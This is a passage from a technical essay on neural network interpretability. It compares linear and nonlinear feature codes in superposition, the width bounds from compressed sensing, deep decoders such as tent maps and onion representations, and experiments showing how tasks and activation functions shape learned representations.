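Conversely, if this inequality holds for every such u, then some h achieves accuracy ε, by linear programming duality. For inputs with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1, the left side can be as large as the sum of the k largest |u_i|. So these readers can keep every error below 1/2 exactly when, for every nonzero u of this kind, the k largest |u_i| add up to less than half the sum of all |u_i|.

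In compressed sensing, this condition is called the *null space property*. It holds exactly when the smallest-sum decoder recovers every list with k active features from the linear code with directions W_i. A width of order k log(n/k) is therefore enough for affine readers too, if the encoder is unrestricted. This answers part of the question Garg and colleagues leave open about reading nonlinear codes.

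| Encoder | Reader | Order of the width | k = 10, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted sum | Between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | 500 to 1,400 |
| Linear | Smallest-sum decoder | k log(n/k) | 115 |
| Unrestricted | Weighted sum | k log(n/k) | 115 |
| Unrestricted | ReLU | 2k + 1 is enough | 21 |

The bound of order k² thus comes from combining linear reading with a linear encoder. If every combination of k features has to be readable, a nonlinear encoder can use less width while the readers remain weighted sums. Under squared error, the best code for the same readers would still be linear, so the loss again matters more than the linearity of the readers. The nonlinear encoder also has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a small network may not be able to do.

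### Typical inputs

Most combinations of features are much easier to read than the worst one. With random directions in m dimensions, each active feature adds interference of about 1/√m, with a random sign, to a reading. In the worst case, the contributions from k active features all have the same sign and add up to about k/√m. Usually they partly cancel, leaving about √(k/m).

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives an explicit width for this case. For any fixed set of k active features and random directions, all n readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if there is no noise and

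m ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2n/δ).

For k = 10, n = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 38,000 dimensions, compared with 570,000 for the guarantee that covers every input. The two results are consistent because covering all sets of k features at once requires δ to be smaller than 1 divided by the number of such sets. The logarithm of that number is about k log(n/k), which brings the width back to order k².

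A reader can have a low R² even when its errors are small. In the example with 38,000 dimensions, interference has a variance of about k/m, or 0.00026. With ten of a million yes-or-no features on at a time, each feature is on with probability p = 0.00001, and its variance is about the same. A plain affine reader is nearly always within 0.1 of the correct value, but its squared error is about 26 times as large as that of a reader that always returns zero, because it picks up a little interference on every input and its feature is on only once in 100,000 inputs. The best affine readers shrink their output to reduce this error, but they explain only 4 percent of the variance.

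A ReLU with a bias of −0.1 turns almost all the false readings into zero and lowers the correct reading from 1 to about 0.9, which leaves about 1 percent of the variance unexplained. Garg and colleagues' result that an activation function barely reduces the required width still holds, because it concerns the hardest combination of active features, and such combinations have almost no weight in the average loss.

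Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the readout ReLU(WᵀWx + b) for n binary features in m dimensions, and count a reading as successful if the output is positive for exactly the active features. They prove that if features turn on at random, this works with high probability for up to order m/log n active features on average, provided that the feature directions overlap little and spread evenly through the space. If it must work for every combination of active features, random directions allow only about √(m/log n) features to be active together. With 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these expressions are about 720 and 27. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* explains why such success is compatible with a lower limit on the error of linear readouts. A threshold at 1/2 only requires the total interference to stay below a margin, while an accurate linear reading requires it to be close to zero.

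### When sharing dimensions pays

Sparsity also affects whether training stores a feature at all. In the Redwood model, the network has to compute Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, using fewer squaring neurons than features. For independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* derives the average loss

(κ − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)².

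The first sum is the error in the features' own contributions, and the second is interference. Higher kurtosis makes the first sum more important, so the network gains more from representing extra features despite the interference.

The threshold of 3 can be derived for two equally important features (v_1 = v_2 = 1) and one neuron. Storing only one feature gives a loss of κ − 1. Storing both with the same squared length s gives a loss of 2(κ − 1)(1 − s)² + 4s², which is smallest at s = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where it equals 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). This minimum is below κ − 1 exactly when κ is above 3.

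In the Redwood solution, features with different importances can share dimensions only if their importances differ by a factor of less than (κ − 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, this factor is 8.5 at p = 0.1 and about 90 at p = 0.01. Rare features can therefore share dimensions with much more important ones. A feature with a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak and heavy tails) can also share dimensions, even though it is almost never exactly zero, because its kurtosis is 6.

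Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the transition in much larger versions of the ReLU toy model. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally important features with the same distribution, with 50 active on average. In narrow models, training still split the features into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and another with lengths close to zero. Even these models represented more features than they had dimensions. As the width increased, the first group grew to include every feature.

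The transition occurs because dropping a feature raises the loss by an amount that does not depend on m, while the interference from storing it falls as m grows. Guo and colleagues estimate that the two balance at a width of order E log(n/E), where E = np is the average number of active features. In their experiment this expression is about 265, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant. It has the same form as the compressed sensing bound, even though the readers here are single ReLU units, because the training loss averages over random combinations of features. Their calculation treats interference as Gaussian noise, and its predictions agreed well with the trained models.

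Below the transition, the loss grows roughly in proportion to E. Well above it, the loss grows roughly as E² and falls as 1/m. At a width of 1,000, Guo and colleagues' formula for large models predicts that about 13 percent of the features' variance is unexplained, whereas the best affine readers would leave 90 percent unexplained. They also found that a model must be wider to represent all the features when their probabilities are unequal, but that the loss is lower because common features take up more of the space.

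### Two effects of sparsity on the choice of code

All of these trained models have a linear encoder, so they show how sparsity reduces the error of a linear code, but not how a linear code compares with other codes. We can make that comparison in the triangle by keeping the three ReLU readers with weights W_1, W_2 and W_3 and letting the encoder compute any function of three yes-or-no features.

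When only feature 1 is on, h must satisfy W_1·h = 1, W_2·h ≤ 0 and W_3·h ≤ 0. With W_1 = (1, 0), every point (1, t) with t between −0.58 and 0.58 meets these conditions. The linear code uses t = 0, but the readers return the same values at every point on this segment.

When features 1 and 2 are both on, the linear code gives h = W_1 + W_2, and both readings are 1/2. An unrestricted encoder can use 2(W_1 + W_2) instead. The first two weighted sums are then 1, and the third is −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. With this encoder, all inputs with at most two active features can be read without error. If all three features are on, at least one of the three weighted sums must be zero or negative, so the encoder can get only two readings right. The average loss is p³, compared with 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the linear code.

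| p | Variance unexplained, linear code | Variance unexplained, best code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.1% | 0.37% |
| 0.01 | 0.51% | 0.003% |

As p falls, the linear code's loss shrinks, but it rises relative to the minimum, from 16 times the minimum at p = 0.1 to about 150 times at p = 0.01. By contrast, the keep-the-larger code only halved the loss of a linear code, at every p. In the triangle, the best code's advantage grows because a rare feature is usually off, and the reader for an off feature is correct whenever its weighted sum is zero or less. But the linear code's loss is already so small at p = 0.01 that an encoder that learned the better code would reduce the loss by only half a percent of the variance.

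High sparsity therefore makes it hard to tell why a network has a linear code. The readouts would also work with many other codes, but changing a code that already works on nearly every input would reduce the training error very little. An experiment with an unrestricted encoder would be more informative at p = 0.3, where the error is substantial and the better code removes most of it.

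## Depth of the layers that read the code

Every reader so far has taken one weighted sum of h and applied at most one activation function. In a real network many more layers follow, and some of them could decode h before later layers compute with the result. The accessibility argument allows for this, but its premise 4 is that a network loses more by decoding than it gains from a compact code. We can check that premise on small examples by counting the neurons and the errors.

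### Two features in one number

In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues describe a nonlinear code that packs two features with values between 0 and 1 into one hidden dimension. In the notation used here it is

h = (⌊Zx_1⌋ + x_2)/Z,

where Z is a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The code cuts the range of x_1 into Z segments, keeps only the number of the segment, and uses the space inside the segment for x_2. With Z = 3, x_1 = 0.6 and x_2 = 0.3, the segment number is ⌊1.8⌋ = 1 and h is 1.3/3, or about 0.433. To decode it, multiply by 3. The whole-number part of 1.3 places x_1 in the middle third, where the best guess is 0.5, and the remainder of 0.3 is x_2.

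Suppose both features are always active and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then x_2 has no error, and the error on x_1 comes from guessing the middle of a segment of width 1/Z, so the expected total squared error is 1/(12Z²). The best linear code with affine readers has an error of 1/12, so even Z = 3 reduces the error by a factor of nine.

A one-layer reader does not get this benefit. The best weighted sum of h explains only 1/Z² of the variance of x_2, or 11 percent at Z = 3. The total error is 0.092, slightly higher than the linear code's 0.083. As h increases, x_2 rises and drops back Z times, but a single unit's output can only rise or only fall, as in the three-value example.

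Ordinary networks compute continuous functions, so they have to replace the rounding with a staircase that has steep risers:

S(x) = Σ_{j=1}^{Z−1} [ReLU(Zx − j + ε) − ReLU(Zx − j)]/ε.

Elhage and colleagues count two neurons per line segment and estimate that the code needs 12 neurons for each of the Z segments. It would then begin to beat a linear code at 36 neurons, for encoding and decoding together. A more economical construction is possible. The encoder can compute h = (S(x_1) + x_2)/Z with four neurons for the staircase at Z = 3 and one to pass on x_2. The decoder can apply the same staircase to h and return

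x′_1 = (S(h) + 1/2)/Z and x′_2 = Zh − S(h),

which takes four neurons and one more to pass on h. That makes ten neurons in total. With ε = 0.1, the error is about 0.05, still well below 0.083.

Some steepness is unavoidable. At each point on the edge of the square that contains all pairs (x_1, x_2), consider the value of h minus its value at the opposite point. This difference has the opposite sign halfway around the edge, so for a continuous encoder it must be zero somewhere. There, two opposite points have the same h but are at least 1 apart, so a reader of any depth is off by at least 1/2 on one of them. Steep risers make such inputs rare but cannot eliminate them.

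### Noise and the segment boundaries

The rounding code's second weakness is that a small error in h can cause a large decoding error. For example, if x_2 = 0.98 and x_1 is in the first of three segments, then h = 0.327. Adding noise of 0.01 moves h past the boundary at 1/3, so the decoder returns 0.01 for x_2 instead of 0.98 and places x_1 in the wrong segment.

Let the noise be +η or −η with equal probability, with Zη below 1. For the exact code with rounding, the total squared error is

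1/(12Z²) + Z²η² + (Z − 1)η(1 − 2Zη + 1/Z²).

The first term is the rounding error. The second is the ordinary effect of noise, since the decoder multiplies the noise by Z along with x_2. The last comes from jumps across a boundary, which happen with probability (Z − 1)η and each add almost 1 to the error. At Z = 3 and η = 0.01, the jumps contribute 0.021 and the ordinary noise only 0.0009.

| Code | No noise | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 |
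|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one feature stored | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Rounding, Z = 3 | 0.0093 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.113 |
| Rounding, Z = 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0098 | 0.084 | 0.255 |

Ten segments are no better than a linear code when the noise is 1 percent of the range, and three segments are already worse when it is 5 percent.

Most of this damage comes from the way the segments are laid end to end, and storing 1 − x_2 instead of x_2 in every second segment prevents it. The values on the two sides of each boundary then agree. In the example above, the noise moves h into a reversed segment, and the decoder returns 0.99 instead of 0.98. At Z = 10 and η = 0.01, the total error falls from 0.084 to about 0.011, even if the reader of x_1 just returns h. So x_1 remains linearly accessible to within 1/Z, and only x_2 needs a reader with more than one layer.

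The folds help only the decoder, because the encoder's output still has to jump for most values of x_2 when x_1 passes from one segment to the next.

### Folding instead of adding neurons

To decode x_2 from the folded code, the reader has to compute a zigzag with Z straight pieces. In a single hidden layer, each corner of the zigzag needs its own ReLU neuron, so the layer must have at least Z − 1 of them. Depth makes the same function much cheaper. Two neurons compute the tent map,

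T(h) = 2ReLU(h) − 4ReLU(h − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as h goes from 1/2 to 1. Applying T to its own output folds the line again. During the first half of the interval T(h) runs through its whole range once, so T(T(h)) goes up and down, and the same happens in the second half. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. After L layers there are 2^L pieces, from only 2L neurons.

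Matus Telgarsky used repeated tent maps in 2015 to prove that a shallow network may need exponentially many neurons to match a deep one. For stored features, the construction reads out binary digits. Suppose h contains L yes-or-no features as

h = x_1/2 + x_2/4 + … + x_L/2^L.

Applying the tent map L times returns x_L exactly. If three features have the values 1, 0 and 1, h is 5/8, and three applications give 3/4, 1/2 and 1, the value of the third feature. As h runs through its 2^L possible values, x_L alternates between 0 and 1, so a single hidden layer needs a corner at every value except the first and last. For ten features, one layer needs 1,022 neurons, while ten layers need 20 in total. To get all L features, each layer can instead check whether the first remaining binary digit is 1, subtract it if so, and double the rest. This takes three neurons per layer, plus neurons that carry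 the digits already found.

Like the earlier example h = x_1 + 2x_2, this digit code is a linear representation whose features are not linearly accessible. A deep reader can therefore use a very compact code for yes-or-no features even when the encoder is linear. The encoder has to round continuous features, which makes their code nonlinear.

Depth does not reduce the need for precision. The zigzag has a slope of 2^L however the network computes it, so at L = 10 an error of 0.0001 in h becomes an error of about 0.1 in the output. The deep version does avoid very large weights, since none exceeds 8 even after each layer absorbs the factors of the one before it.

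### Layers that decode overlapping directions

A deep reader can also be useful for an ordinary linear code in superposition. Let h = Wx as in the toy model, and let each layer improve an estimate x̂ of the feature values:

new x̂ = ReLU(x̂ + Wᵀ(h − Wx̂) − λ).

The layer computes what h would be if the estimate x̂ were right, subtracts this from the actual h, and takes the dot product of the difference with each feature's direction. The constant λ suppresses small false readings. Starting from x̂ = 0, the first layer computes ReLU(Wᵀh − λ), which is the toy model's readout with a bias of −λ. The toy model thus performs only the first step of a longer procedure. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained networks with this layered structure, learning each step's weights from data.

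Take the three directions at 120 degrees, with values 0.8, 0.6 and 0 and with λ = 0. The estimates after successive layers are:

| Layer | x̂_1 | x̂_2 | x̂_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| True value | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each layer halves the larger of the two errors. The reader's total squared error is 0.25 with one layer and 0.004 with four, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

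This reader takes more than one step but keeps the linear encoder. It is also much less sensitive to noise than the rounding code. When both directions in the example are active, an error in h grows by a factor of at most about 1.4 by the time it reaches the feature values, and there is no boundary where a small error becomes a large one. As in compressed sensing, the required width is of order k log(n/k) instead of roughly k². Elhage and colleagues mention this comparison and call compressed sensing algorithms much more powerful than their one-layer reader.

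Each step keeps an estimate of every feature, so a network that stores a million features would need layers a million neurons wide, even if the next computation uses only one feature. Few networks are wide enough to do this for all their features at once. Still, the example weakens the link between depth and nonlinear codes, because extra reading layers also make linear codes more useful.

### Three reasons against compact codes

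Elhage and colleagues give three reasons why they don't expect models to use nonlinear compression widely. The first is that a network has to decompress the features before it can compute with them naturally, so compression is worthwhile only if it saves space over many layers. This argument seems right for a feature that several layers use. Each layer must either decode the feature again or find a decoded copy in h, and the copy takes up the space that compression was meant to save. The argument is less convincing for a feature that an early layer stores and only one late layer needs.

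The second reason is that gradient descent may have difficulty learning the steep functions, and getting encoder and decoder to match. The start of the process, at least, is open. Take the best linear code for two dense features, h = x_1, whose readers return h for x_1 and 1/2 for x_2. Now change both sides slightly:

h = x_1 − 0.3 sin(2πx_1)(x_2 − 1/2)

x′_2 = 1/2 + 0.13 cos(2πh).

A large x_2 now pushes h toward the nearer end of the interval, where the cosine is high. The total error falls by 7 percent, and smaller changes in the same proportion also reduce it. With affine readers, no encoder can improve on the linear code. Adding one hidden layer to the reader, enough to approximate the cosine, therefore turns the linear code from an optimum into a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions.

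Training would leave such a point slowly. The reader of x_2 does not use h, and h contains no information about x_2, so changing only the encoder or only the reader has no benefit. The benefit of changing both grows with the square of the change, so it is tiny at first. The calculation also does not show that training would continue to a code with several sharp segments.

Their third reason is the number of neurons the code needs. Using ten neurons instead of 36 makes the code look less demanding, and depth saves even more neurons when Z is large. But Elhage and colleagues also point out that one hidden dimension and dense features are an unfavorable case for superposition, and a calculation supports this. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, and the rounding code uses one of its three segments for an inactive x_1 and the other two for its active values. Its error is then p/48.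 A linear code with the two features in opposite directions, read by single ReLU units, has an error of p²/3, which is smaller whenever p is below 1/16. At p = 0.01, the linear code's error is 0.00003 and the rounding code's is 0.0002. So for rare features, the simple reader needs fewer neurons and is also more accurate, unless the rounding code gets many more segments.

### Tests with deeper autoencoders

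No one appears to have published the deep-autoencoder experiment that Elhage and colleagues proposed, although the literature on autoencoders is large and may contain one. Later toy models mostly changed things other than depth. *The Persian Rug* (2024) gave the encoder and decoder separate weights but kept a linear encoder and a single ReLU layer to read the code. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner changed only the activation function. The ReLU autoencoders in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* also had only one layer reading the code, and their data were correlated.

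*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a two-layer autoencoder with a linear decoder gets stuck at a certain error on sparse data, and shows that adding a nonlinearity after the decoder lowers this error. But the encoder has only one layer, so the result doesn't show which code a deep encoder would learn.

### A network that reads in several steps

The best evidence comes from a different architecture, the recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates the same hidden vector with the same weights at every step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to memorize and repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much of each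 new input enters the hidden vector. After the last symbol, the network had to produce the sequence from its hidden vector, with only its own previous output as input at each step.

Networks of every size, from 48 to 1,024 hidden dimensions, learned the task. To find out how they stored the sequence, Csordás and colleagues edited the hidden vector and checked whether the network then produced a sequence with the matching change. For the first edit, they assumed that each position has its own linear subspace. They trained a rotation of the hidden space, assigned the rotated dimensions to positions, and swapped in the values from another sequence. For the second, they did the same with pairs of neighboring symbols. For the third, they assumed that every position uses the same directions at a different scale. To replace a symbol, they added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors,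 multiplied by a factor that depends on the position.

| Hidden dimensions | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit: subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Edit: subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit: scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the edit by scale worked. Csordás and colleagues call this encoding by scale an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer after another. They illustrate it with a toy version in which each symbol enters the hidden vector at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. All five training runs of this version reached perfect accuracy.

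A case with one dimension and two symbols, +1 and −1, shows the procedure. The sequence +1, −1, +1 has the code

h = 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76.

All later symbols together can contribute at most 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 0.67, so the sign of h gives the first symbol. The network outputs +1, receives it back as input and subtracts it, which leaves −0.24. The sign of this remainder gives the second symbol. Subtracting that symbol's contribution of −0.4 leaves 0.16, whose sign gives the third. The network decodes one symbol per step, as the digit extractor decoded one digit per layer. Unrolled over time, a recurrent network is a deep network whose layers all share their weights, so it has nine layers in which to decode nine symbols.

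The hidden size matters because 30 symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the large networks have room for a separate direction for each combination, while the small ones need to distinguish only 30 directions at several scales. The behavior of the gates fits this explanation, since individual gates close sharply at particular positions in the network with 1,024 dimensions, while all the gates close gradually together in the one with 64. However, the edit by scale also works on the large networks, so its success alone does not show which code a network uses.

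They also trained networks that received no feedback from their own outputs. This is close to the comparison that the toy models lack, because only the reader changes while the architecture, size and task stay the same. With 64 dimensions, the networks without feedback still solved the task, and a linear probe recovered the whole sequence from their hidden vectors 89 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the networks with feedback. At 128 dimensions, the figures were 98 and 31 percent. The networks without feedback also took several steps to produce the sequence, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference by itself. However, they could not settle on a symbol and then remove it. But a GRU uses the same weights for storing and for reading, so the feedback may have affected the encoder in other ways too.

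The warning by Shi and colleagues about low linear-probe scores also applies to some nonlinear probes here. With 64 dimensions and feedback, a small multilayer network used to recover all positions at once succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for a probe that decoded one symbol, subtracted it and continued.

Lee and colleagues list this result among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent all their features as linear directions. Whether it is one depends on the definition. If "symbol a in position j" counts as a yes-or-no feature, the toy version's hidden vector is a sum of one fixed vector per active feature, so its code is linear in the sense used here. The vectors for the same symbol in different positions point in the same direction and differ only in length. The edits suggest that the trained networks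 are also at least roughly additive, since adding a vector chosen without regard to the rest of the sequence worked 87 percent of the time at 64 dimensions. The networks with feedback may therefore still represent their features linearly, even though they lost linear accessibility.

This kind of storage suits a task in which the network needs the symbols in order. A layer that needed only the seventh symbol would first have to remove the six before it, and Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that onion representations cannot serve as a general memory with arbitrary access. They tested only GRUs, but they suspect that transformers could learn something similar when many features have to fit in a small space. The networks learned these codes even at 16-bit precision, possibly by averaging over many redundant dimensions.

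## Trained networks under different tasks, readers and activation functions

The original toy model could not have learned a nonlinear code, but a network with nonlinear layers before its hidden vector can. Researchers in neuroscience and interpretability have examined many such networks and found linear codes in some but not others. The readers in the experiments below are nearly always weighted sums, so they cannot explain this difference, which comes mostly from the task and in one case from the activation function in the encoder.

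### Many classifiers reading one layer

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, used one network to scramble five independent variables into the activity of 500 units, only about 4 percent of which were active at a time. A linear readout fitted to this activity on one half of the possible values did much worse on the other half. A second network passed the activity through several layers to a hidden layer of 50 units and was trained to answer yes-or-no questions about which side of a random plane the original five values lay on, with a different plane for each question. Each answer came from its own reader, a weighted sum of the 50 units followed by a sigmoid.

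To test the code, Johnston and Fusi froze the network, fitted a linear regression for the five variables on half of their range, and measured the share of variance it explained (r²) on the other half. When the network had trained on a single question, the hidden layer collapsed onto one dimension and the variables were lost. With nine training questions, r² exceeded 0.8. After the network had trained on eight questions, a linear classifier for a question it had never seen, tested in the same way, was more than 90 percent accurate.

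The hidden layer became linear in the variables, even when every layer was as wide as the input. The network could have kept the input's structure, because a linear readout could already answer random questions of this kind from the scrambled input.

Johnston and Fusi explain this with a simplified squared-error loss,

½ Σ_i (sign(a_i·x) − w_i·h)²,

where a_i is perpendicular to plane i and w_i contains the weights of reader i. As in the earlier derivation for an unrestricted encoder, the best h is linear in the readers' targets. The targets are answers of +1 or −1, which are not linear in x. But if a_i and a_j have length 1 and their dot product is g, the two answers have a correlation of (2/π) arcsin(g), which is close to 0.64g. The answers are therefore correlated in almost the same pattern as the weighted sums a_i·x, and those sums span only five dimensions, however many questions there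 are.

If h were exactly a linear transform of the answers, the code's linearity, measured by r², would be 2/π, or 0.64, for five perpendicular planes and about 0.76 for nine planes spread as evenly as possible. The trained networks had slightly higher r² values, which suggests that the hidden layer also contained some graded information about how far x was from each plane.

However, a hidden layer could reach an r² of 0.8 without storing the full values. The planes in the basic experiment all pass through the origin, so the answers depend on the direction of x but not on its length. For five normally distributed variables, a code containing only the direction would still reach an r² of about 0.9, because the length varies little. Johnston and Fusi also shifted the planes away from the origin, which makes the answers depend on length too, and r² again passed 0.8 with nine questions.

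Their most useful control changed the questions but kept the same readers, which were weighted sums with sigmoids. They divided the range of each variable into two or three parts and randomly assigned "yes" or "no" to every cell of the grid. The answers to two such questions are nearly uncorrelated, so no small set of directions works for many of them. Networks trained only on grid questions did not develop a linear code for the variables. When training also included 15 questions about planes, the code stayed strongly linear, even with more than 45 grid questions.

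So networks trained with linear readers learned a code that was linear in the five variables only when the answers were nearly linear in them. The experiment also doesn't test superposition, since 50 units can hold five variables in separate directions.

### Noisy observations and one task at a time

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, extended this work to networks that receive a series of noisy observations. In their main experiment, two variables between −0.5 and 0.5 stay fixed during a trial. At each of 20 steps, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added to both, and a fixed, random three-layer network scrambles the result. A recurrent network of 64 ReLU units receives the scrambled observations and is trained to output which side of each of several lines the true values lie on.

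They prove that a network that gives the correct probability for every question must encode the best estimate of the variables, provided that the observations are noisy and the questions cover all directions. This requires at least as many questions as variables. If the average observation lies a distance d from a line and has standard error s, the probability of "yes" is Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Each probability therefore determines a distance, and enough distances determine a position, just as a phone's location can be calculated from its distances to several transmitters. Without noise, the correct probability is always 0 or 1 and shows only which side of the line the position is on.

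This is a case of the log-odds rule for cross-entropy, by which the weighted sum inside each reader must equal the log-odds of "yes". For the code to be linear in the variables, the log-odds must be proportional to the distance. Vafidis and colleagues argue that this is approximately true because the sigmoid and Φ have similar shapes. The approximation is good near the line but gets worse further away:

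| Distance from the line, in standard errors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "yes" | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 15.1 |
| Log-odds if proportional to distance | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

After 20 observations the standard error is about 0.045. The average distance from a line through the middle of the square, parallel to one side, is 0.25, or 5.6 standard errors. A perfect classifier would therefore have a noticeably curved code over much of the square. Using a proportional code instead barely increases the cross-entropy, because at that distance the proportional value already brings the loss below 0.0001. I suspect the trained networks are more linear than the theorem requires because curvature would reduce their loss so little.

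The networks encoded the variables very linearly. A regression fitted on three quadrants of the square reached a median r² of 0.96 on the fourth, compared with 0.97 when fitted on all four. Noise limits even a perfect estimate to 0.976. With more variables, the regression did badly when there were fewer questions than variables and improved once there were at least as many. Small transformers needed fewer questions than the recurrent networks for a good result. More noise during training also improved r² on the unseen quadrant, although it made the networks' answers less accurate. The code was still linear when the two variables had a correlation of 0.97 during training, and also when some questions were about whether their product exceeded a threshold.

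In a further experiment, Vafidis and colleagues trained the network on two questions but told it each time which one to answer. The network stored the answer-relevant quantity for each question along its own line, in a separate region of the hidden space, and the two variables could no longer be decoded. This happened even though the experiment omitted the scrambling network, which should have made a linear code easier to learn. Johnston and Fusi, by contrast, got a linear code from training examples that each had the answer to only one question. Their network received no cue, so it had to prepare all the answers on every input. A linear code therefore seems to depend on whether the hidden vector has to serve many readers at once, rather than on whether each training example tests them all.

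### Tanh and ReLU in the encoder

The clearest evidence that linear readers do not determine the code comes from an experiment that varied only the encoder's activation function. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to label two of four clusters of random inputs "yes" and the other two "no". The output was a weighted sum of the hidden layer followed by a sigmoid. The output weights were fixed at +1 or −1, but training them made no essential difference. Some networks used ReLU in the hidden layer and others used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1.

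The tanh and ReLU networks both learned the labels, and a linear readout could recover the labels from either hidden layer. Alleman and colleagues measured how similar the hidden vectors were for every pair of inputs, and correlated these similarities with those between the labels and those between the raw inputs. The tanh layers came to reflect the structure of the labels, while the ReLU layers kept more of the inputs' structure. During training, a grouping of the clusters that the network had not been trained on became harder to decode from the tanh layers and easier to decode from the ReLU layers.

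The explanation lies in the slope of the activation function. When a hidden neuron has weights w, each training input x_i changes them by an amount proportional to

ε_i f′(w·x_i) x_i,

where ε_i contains the error and the output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. For ReLU the slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so a neuron learns only from inputs that already activate it. For tanh the slope is largest near zero and shrinks in both directions, so the neuron learns most from inputs to which it does not yet respond strongly.

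A small calculation shows the effect. Let the four inputs be perpendicular vectors of length 1, give the neuron a positive output weight, and assume, as Alleman and colleagues do, that the error is the same size for every input. After equal amounts of training, the outputs are:

| Input and label | 1, yes | 2, yes | 3, no | 4, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum at the start | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
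| ReLU output after training | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh output after training | 0.87 | 0.77 | −0.77 | −0.87 |

The ReLU neuron has become a detector for input 1 and does not respond to input 2, although both have the same label. Other ReLU neurons, which started with different weights, respond to input 2, and the output layer adds up the ReLU neurons' outputs. The tanh neuron's output has become nearly a copy of the label.

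Results from two modified activation functions support this explanation. A ReLU that also levels off at 1 behaved almost exactly like tanh, although it is not symmetric around zero. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it is linear around zero had only a modest effect. The important property is therefore leveling off on both sides. Tanh and ReLU differed in the same way in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and in convolutional networks trained on photographs, including ResNet-18, although the size of the difference varied.

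With two labels, we can relate this result to the difference between linear representation and linear accessibility. Alleman and colleagues gave the four clusters the label pairs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and about half of the ReLU neurons came to respond mainly to a single cluster. In the extreme case, with one such neuron per cluster, the hidden vectors are

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1).

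A linear readout can recover both labels exactly from h. The sum of the first two entries equals the first label, and the sum of the first and third equals the second. But the code has no fixed direction for either label. Switching on the first label changes h by (1, 0, −1, 0) when the second label is on and by (0, 1, 0, −1) when it is off, and these two changes are perpendicular.

The two networks learned different codes even though their readers, labels and loss were the same, so linear reading alone cannot explain the difference. Linear readers require the labels to be decodable, which they were in both networks, but they don't force the encoder to remove the remaining differences between inputs. Here the tanh function does that. ReLU networks can also learn linear codes, as the recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues did, but those were trained on many related tasks, while the smallest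 networks here were trained on one or two. The networks here also had plenty of hidden dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when features have to share them.

### Black pieces and my pieces

In language and game models, nobody chooses the variables in advance, so researchers must guess which ones the network stores. The best-known wrong first guess was that the Othello network stores each square as black or white. Linear probes recover the board poorly with those labels but well with "mine" and "yours".

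The two descriptions differ by a product. Let b be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A piece belongs to the player whose turn it is when b·t = 1. If the hidden vector stores this product and t along separate directions, color is itself a product of two stored quantities, which is the XOR problem again. A linear probe can then read both quantities perfectly and still do no better than chance on color. (Real probes can do better, for instance because one color holds some squares more often.)

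The rules of the game also make ownership the better quantity to store. In Othello, a player may place a piece on an empty square if a line of the opponent's pieces lies between it and another of the player's own. Take the simplest case, with three squares in a row. With yes-or-no features for ownership, one neuron can detect such a move for either player:

ReLU(square 1 empty + square 2 yours + square 3 mine − 2).

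If the features encoded color, the network would need two neurons instead of one for every such pattern on the board, one for black's moves and one for white's. Both neurons would also need an input indicating whose turn it is.

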